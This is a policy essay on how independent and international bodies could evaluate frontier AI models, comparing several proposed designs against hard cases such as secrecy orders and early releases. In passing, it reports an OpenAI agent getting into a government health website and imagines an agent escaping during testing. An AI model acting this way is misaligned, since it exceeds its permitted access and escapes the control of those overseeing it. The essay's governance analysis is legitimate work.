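Evaluators can depend on developers even without being paid by them. METR normally takes no payment from AI companies, but it gets free computing and access to unreleased models, which it says "incentivize a cordial relationship". It also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some developers' staff, and that some of its people have close personal relationships with them. Such ties are hard to avoid with only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, so readers should probably expect evaluators to at least disclose them.

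On 18 September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter has five conditions for outsiders who work inside a developer, and current practice falls short of most of them:

| Condition | How practice compares |
| --- | --- |
| Evaluators are independent and have no other significant business with developers | Accenture owns Anthropic's first embedded evaluator and also helps companies adopt Anthropic's products. |
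| Developers admit several evaluators, who can say where they disagree | OpenAI has named four, but each has its own subject. |
| Evaluators publish their findings after a time-limited removal of sensitive details | Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. |
| Developers don't retaliate, and funding survives a bad report | A developer can simply choose someone else for the next model. |
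| Access matches that of highly privileged employees, including private talks with staff | Apollo may talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved. |

Many signatories run evaluation organisations and would gain from these conditions. They can't easily impose them by jointly refusing work that doesn't meet them, because evaluators also compete with each other and a joint boycott could break competition law. A buyer or a government can insist on the conditions without that problem.

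### Do private bodies cross borders more easily?

Supporters of private bodies argue that they can work where governments can't. A developer can admit a foreign non-profit by contract, without a treaty, and it has less reason to fear that a non-profit will pass secrets to a rival power. For example, nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War founded a world association in 1989, after the Chernobyl accident. Its teams have inspected plants in countries whose governments barely trusted each other.

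The association worked across borders because governments allowed it. A private evaluator can avoid months of diplomacy, but it still can't escape a direct order from the home state. A contract with SAFA, for example, wouldn't have protected foreign evaluators from the American directive of June 2026.

Private bodies also have a legitimacy problem in states without a developer. The people on SAFA's reported shortlists for chief executive and chair have made their careers in American government and business. Reserving seats for America's allies wouldn't help most of the countries that buy American models. Under Ball's proposal, developers that accept private certifiers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse. If that protection covered claims from abroad, a bank in Barbados could lose its right to sue without having had any say in the arrangement.

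Some governments have decided not to rely on arrangements made by the companies. Australia announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate to make frontier developers allow independent evaluation, with a new regulator and "significant penalties", according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). On the same day it released a review of how an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website. Eswatini's standards authority and the company AICE Africa have started a centre where they plan to test AI systems in African languages and local conditions, though it doesn't have a laboratory yet. AICE's head wants Africa to depend less on outside evaluators, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre*. Neither country can order an American developer to hand over an unreleased model.

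Both could still use a private body's tests if they had some say in them. Suppose SAFA wants its audits to count when hospitals and ministries buy AI. Thirty governments could accept the audits on condition that any one of them can add a danger to the test list, pay for that test with public money, and get the result on the same day as the US government.

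## Published proposals tested on four hard cases

If thirty governments set conditions for using SAFA's audits, they would be bargaining over a body that American companies had designed. Researchers have also designed evaluation bodies from scratch, though nobody had built one by early December 2026. The researchers disagree mainly about whether such a body should examine developers or the governments that regulate them.

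### Checking the regulator instead of the developer

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states. It would work like this:

1. Members agree on minimum standards for regulating civilian frontier AI.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulator deals with the developers.
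3. The organisation checks the law and the regulator, and certifies the state if both are good enough.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified states. They can also stop selling those states advanced chips.

A state might have to put these bans into its law before getting a certificate. Governments usually struggle to agree on a sanction, but here one would apply unless they acted together to stop it, much as a WTO ruling takes effect unless members agree to block it. The organisation could also monitor firms directly for states that lack the staff and ask for help. The scheme doesn't cover AI that a state builds for its army or intelligence services.

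Trager and colleagues borrowed the idea from organisations that already judge states. Since 1999, auditors from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, have checked whether each member state has proper aviation laws, enough trained inspectors and a working system for licensing pilots and airlines. They don't inspect the airlines themselves. ICAO can't ground an aircraft, but it publishes serious failings so that other states can act on them. In 2015 its auditors found that Thailand had licensed airlines without adequate checks. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the American regulator downgraded Thailand later that year. Thailand then set up a new aviation authority and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017.

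The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, leaves most of the punishment to banks. Teams from other countries assess each state's laws and how well they work, and FATF puts states with serious gaps on a public "grey list". Banks may keep doing business in a listed country, but they check its customers more closely and drop some of them. In a 2021 IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that a listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. FATF decides by consensus, but one member's objection isn't enough to stop a listing. In 2018, Turkey couldn't block Pakistan's listing alone after China and Saudi Arabia dropped their objections.

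FATF has been less of a threat to large powers, which include the states with frontier developers. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies, but the country stayed off the grey list because listing requires wider failings. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine but rejected Ukrainian requests to blacklist it.

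Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would also have an international agency certify how states regulate frontier AI, but his sanction is to bar uncertified states from importing the most advanced chips. Within each state, the regulator would eventually control a "release gate", so developers would need its authorisation, based on independent tests, before releasing a high-risk model. Belfield expects the agency to grow out of the Network, begin with evaluations and later try inspecting data centres. He assumes that better AI will keep requiring much more computing power, and accepts that the plan makes less sense if it doesn't.

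### Inspectors, a consortium and a network

A published draft treaty goes further and would limit the computing power anyone may use to train a model. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency to track chips, check their use and police restricted research, so testing finished models wouldn't be its main task. Fifteen states would sit on its Executive Council. The United States, Russia, China, France and Britain would have permanent seats but no veto. On important matters, the council would seek consensus for 24 hours and then decide by majority.

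Appointing the agency's director-general would take a two-thirds majority, which is ten votes if everyone attends. The five permanent members therefore couldn't block a candidate whom all the others supported. If waiting would be dangerous, the director-general could change the treaty's computing limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a consortium whose first members would be developers and outside evaluators. The consortium would decide which tests matter most, assign them to evaluators and accredit those evaluators. It would also help members respond together when a test reveals a serious danger.

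One advantage of a consortium is simpler communication. If 5 developers, 20 evaluators and 10 regulators each deal directly with everyone in the other two groups, they have 350 relationships to maintain. If each deals only with the consortium, they have 35. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also worried that there were too few evaluators. Their September 2023 list has six evaluators, though they didn't claim it was complete.

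Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, opposes the kind of central institution that the Call for Control raised as a possibility. His model is internet security. After the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted much of the internet in 1988, many countries, companies and universities set up their own response teams, and a forum called FIRST has connected them since 1990. He wants national and regional AI institutes to develop similarly, with common standards, accreditation and controlled access to models. An institute in Nairobi might notice problems with a language or a public service that testers in California would miss.

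Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet, and this concentration matters most for access. In 1988 a university could study the worm on its own computers, but the institute in Nairobi can't study a closed model unless the developer gives it access.

| Design | Powers delegated | Who decides | Access right | Hold over private firms | Sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
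| Certification of states | Setting minimum standards, auditing regulators, certifying states | A board of states with and without frontier developers, technical experts and civil society | To national regulators, and to firms if their state asks for this service | National law | Import bans and chip controls against uncertified states |
| Agency with chip controls | Certifying national rules, later inspecting data centres | The agency on certificates, national regulators on releases | Tests by national institutes and other outsiders, under national law | Release gates and control of chip purchases | No advanced chips for uncertified states |
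| Draft treaty agency | Tracking chips, checking their use, policing restricted research | A majority of a 15-state council, or two thirds for the director-general | Challenge inspections that a majority approves | The laws of treaty members | The council reports breaches to a conference of all members |
| Consortium | Ranking and assigning tests, accrediting evaluators | Developers and evaluators, as members | By agreement with member developers | Membership | A coordinated response to dangerous results |
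| Network of institutes | Common standards and accreditation | Each institute and government for itself | Controlled access for accredited institutes | National rules | Whatever each government's law provides |

### The home state forbids the test

Suppose the American government follows its June 2026 directive to Anthropic with an order that forbids foreigners to test a new model.

Certification of states copes with this surprisingly well because it does not require foreigners to test the model. The American regulator tests it, and the international organisation checks the regulator. Other members learn that the regulator does its job, but they may not learn what it found.

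But the United States would need such a regulator. After the June order, Rasser (2026) complained in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the country has no trusted, standard process for evaluating the security risks of frontier models. He wants Congress to create a review agency with its own emergency powers, protection against industry influence and a path to mutual recognition with allies. Until something like it exists, an honest certifier would have to refuse the United States a certificate, and the other members would have to ban American AI. Norway's ministries and banks would lose models they use every day, so Norway would have a strong reason to vote for a lenient standard.

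Belfield's agency would face the same choice. It would have a further problem because its main sanction is a ban on chips, and American companies design most of the best ones.

Only the draft treaty could give inspectors a legal right to enter against the home state's wishes. Eight of the 15 council members could approve a challenge inspection even if the United States voted no. If only ten members attended, the minimum for a valid meeting, six votes might be enough. An inspection would still be easier to block than under the chemical weapons rule, which requires a three-quarters vote to stop one. Under the draft treaty, an accused state with a seat on the council needs seven other members to vote no or abstain in a full meeting to block an inspection. If it loses the vote, it can still refuse to let inspectors in, as North Korea did in 1993.

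The consortium could give the test to an accredited American evaluator, and the network could leave it to the American institute. In both cases, members abroad would get the result only if the US government let the testers share it. Those members could test the public version after release, unless the order also barred foreigners from using it.

### The home state wants a finding withheld

Now suppose the test goes ahead and shows that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in the software that runs power grids. The home state wants to keep the result secret, with good reason, because publishing the details would help attackers. The other members want to know at least that the danger exists.

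Under certification of states, the home regulator holds the finding. A state could keep its certificate without warning the others, unless the standards specifically require it to warn them. Aviation shows why a general duty to regulate well isn't enough. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the American regulator estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The regulator told pilots how to handle the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair.

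Another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. China grounded the model the next day, and the United States followed two days later. Most of the world learned of the estimate only that December, from a hearing in Congress. Other countries had relied on the American regulator because it was one of the world's most experienced, and a general audit of its competence probably wouldn't have changed their minds.

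Belfield's release gate would let a regulator keep the model off the market without telling anyone why. That would protect foreigners from a commercial release, but not from an agent that escapes during testing or a thief who copies the weights.

Under the draft treaty, the finding may come from the agency's own inspectors, who work for all the members. A majority could then overrule a home state that opposed action. The director-general could also lower the limit on training for 30 days while the council debated. A home state that opposed the lower limit would only have to keep it from winning a majority before the 30 days ran out, but it would need allies to do so.

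In the consortium, the evaluators and probably the developer would know the result before any government did. If the evaluators came from several countries, an American secrecy order might come too late to keep the result in the United States, though it would still bind the developer and any evaluators there. A joint delay by the developers could also violate competition law.

Komaitis writes that a vulnerability "discovered in one country should not remain there". Incident response teams often share what they find, because each expects to need help one day. But a network cannot make an intelligence agency share a flaw it wants to use, so the network's members would depend on the home state's goodwill.

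### The developer releases the model early

Belfield's design deals most clearly with a developer that won't wait for the test to finish. Where a release gate exists, an early release breaks national law, and the company could lose the chips it needs for its next training run. However, the home regulator must be willing to use this power. Under OpenAI's plan for compulsory tests, the same release would be legal once the deadline had passed.

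Certification of states penalises many companies that did nothing wrong. If one of five American developers released a model early and the American regulator ignored it, the other members would have to withdraw the country's certificate and shut out all five. That risk would give the other four developers a good reason to lobby for a strict regulator, but members might hesitate to impose such a large penalty over a single release. ICAO and FATF avoid this problem by publishing failings and giving states time to correct them, and an AI organisation could do the same. A warning and a deadline would come too late to stop that release, but they might prevent the next one.

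The draft treaty covers training more than release, so a developer that exceeded the computing limit would break the rules long before it had a model to sell. The council could react quickly, since it would vote if it reached no consensus within 24 hours, while the IAEA's Board took almost 15 months to report Iran. But if the developer had already published the weights, even a vote on the same day couldn't undo the release.

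A consortium could expel the developer, but the developer could resign first. The threat of expulsion would matter only if membership were worth keeping, for example because hospitals and ministries bought only from members.

Early release would help institutes in a network that were still waiting for access, since they could test the product as customers. But the public would be exposed to the model in the meantime.

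### Two rivals join

If the United States and China both belonged to the body, each might learn from its tests of the other's models how capable they were and which safeguards failed, and an intelligence service could use both kinds of information. Trager and colleagues warn that states may try to use a monitoring organisation to get hold of developers' technology.

Certifying states reduces this danger because foreign inspectors don't have to enter a laboratory. But Washington would have to believe a Chinese regulator's report on a Chinese developer. Auditors could watch the regulator test a model with published weights and then repeat the test elsewhere. This would show that the regulator was competent, but not that it was honest about its own country's best models.

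The draft treaty would subject both countries to limits on their own training and to inspections that the other council members could approve against their will. It would be of little use if either country stayed out.

Belfield's plan mostly postpones the problem by leaving agreements with adversaries to the last phase. It builds on American export controls and includes a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together. A consortium might ask evaluators from a third country such as Singapore to test both sides' models, but it would need permission from both governments.

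A network requires the least of rivals, since each decides what to share. But rivals don't have equal access to each other's models. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so the American institute could test DeepSeek's models in 2025 without asking anyone in China. Chinese testers can't do this with the leading American models, because their developers keep the weights private and don't offer the models to customers in China.

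### What Washington and Beijing agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026 (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping then met at the White House. According to the White House, they agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They also set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and cover both risks and benefits (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

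On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that Trump's next meeting with Xi, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would have been close to what the Network's members already do.

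The presidents met on 19 November, and each side described the outcome differently:

- Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He gave no details of what these would contain or when officials would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).
- Bessent said that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.
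- Xi called for more communication on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese state newspaper.

The presidents therefore discussed AI by the November deadline. But none of these accounts mentions a separate session of the Dialogue or the promised exchange of testing methods, so it is unclear whether the exchange took place. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

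Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. China objected. Bessent also said that American developers needed to stay ahead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

An alert channel suits rival governments because one can warn the other about an escaped agent without revealing how the model works. But each government decides which incidents are serious enough to report, so the channel depends on goodwill.

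### Home states have the least reason to join

All five designs need the states that host the leading developers to take part, and those states have the least to gain. Chatham House, a British think tank, makes this objection about enforceable AI agreements in general. The United States can regulate its own companies without a treaty, so it has no incentive to restrict them through one. China can't accept rules that let outsiders see confidential weights and training methods. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) had already asked how to give states a reason to join an international governance organisation, and left the question open.

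Chatham House also says that Washington prefers to shield the industry from any regulation. The June directive and the White House accord make that claim harder to defend, but the rest of the objection is now stronger. When the American government intervened, it used its power to keep foreigners out. It can already test American models under voluntary agreements, so a shared body would mainly give it foreign evaluators to supervise and findings it couldn't control.

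**Chips and markets.** Supporters of these designs reply that members can offer something valuable in return. Belfield points out that many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, while each type of equipment on the main nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A state that wants to build large data centres could hardly avoid these few suppliers.

But the United States holds most of this leverage. To use it against Washington, members would need help from the Netherlands, where the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines is based, and from Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips and relies on American protection. China would be harder to cut off in the long run because it is building its own chip industry. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips they are allowed to buy, although he thought China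 was probably still many years behind. Better chips might still tempt Beijing, but Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell it only older ones.

"Chips for Peace", a proposal published by the American law and national security website Lawfare, would have the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier AI and share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out. This gives Kenya or Barbados a reason to join, but gives the United States little reason to unless it values having more countries on its side.

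A complete ban on American models would put more pressure on their developers, but it would also hurt the countries that imposed it. FATF's experience suggests a milder penalty. Members could let ministries and banks keep using models from an uncertified state but require extra security checks and insurance for those models. Governments are more likely to carry out this threat than a ban because it would only make American models more expensive for a while.

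**Fear of accidents.** A home state can also suffer from another country's accident, and it can't test a foreign closed model by ordering its own companies to cooperate. In September, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails, but two months later he announced joint guardrails and said of super intelligence, "it may be too super". He was under pressure over growing technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House cyber director.

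Fear has led rivals to cooperate before, but mainly on communication. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, but didn't agree to inspect each other's missile bases until 1987. A serious AI accident could likewise lead to better alerts within months but leave evaluators without access for decades.

**Starting without the United States and China.** Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of states could begin and admit others later. FATF grew this way from 16 members, but the United States was one of the 16. A group without any home state would have less to offer latecomers. It could still test models with published weights and products already on sale, train evaluators, agree on what to buy, and pass on warnings. Most of this requires no permission from the US or Chinese government.

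The founders would also have to decide how much they would later change to bring in a home state. Concessions may not be enough, as happened with the rules for deep-sea mining. Governments adopted those rules in 1982, but the United States and several other industrial countries rejected them. In 1994 governments rewrote the rules, partly to satisfy the United States, and reserved it a seat on the council of the International Seabed Authority. Germany, France, Japan and Britain joined within three years, but the United States never did.
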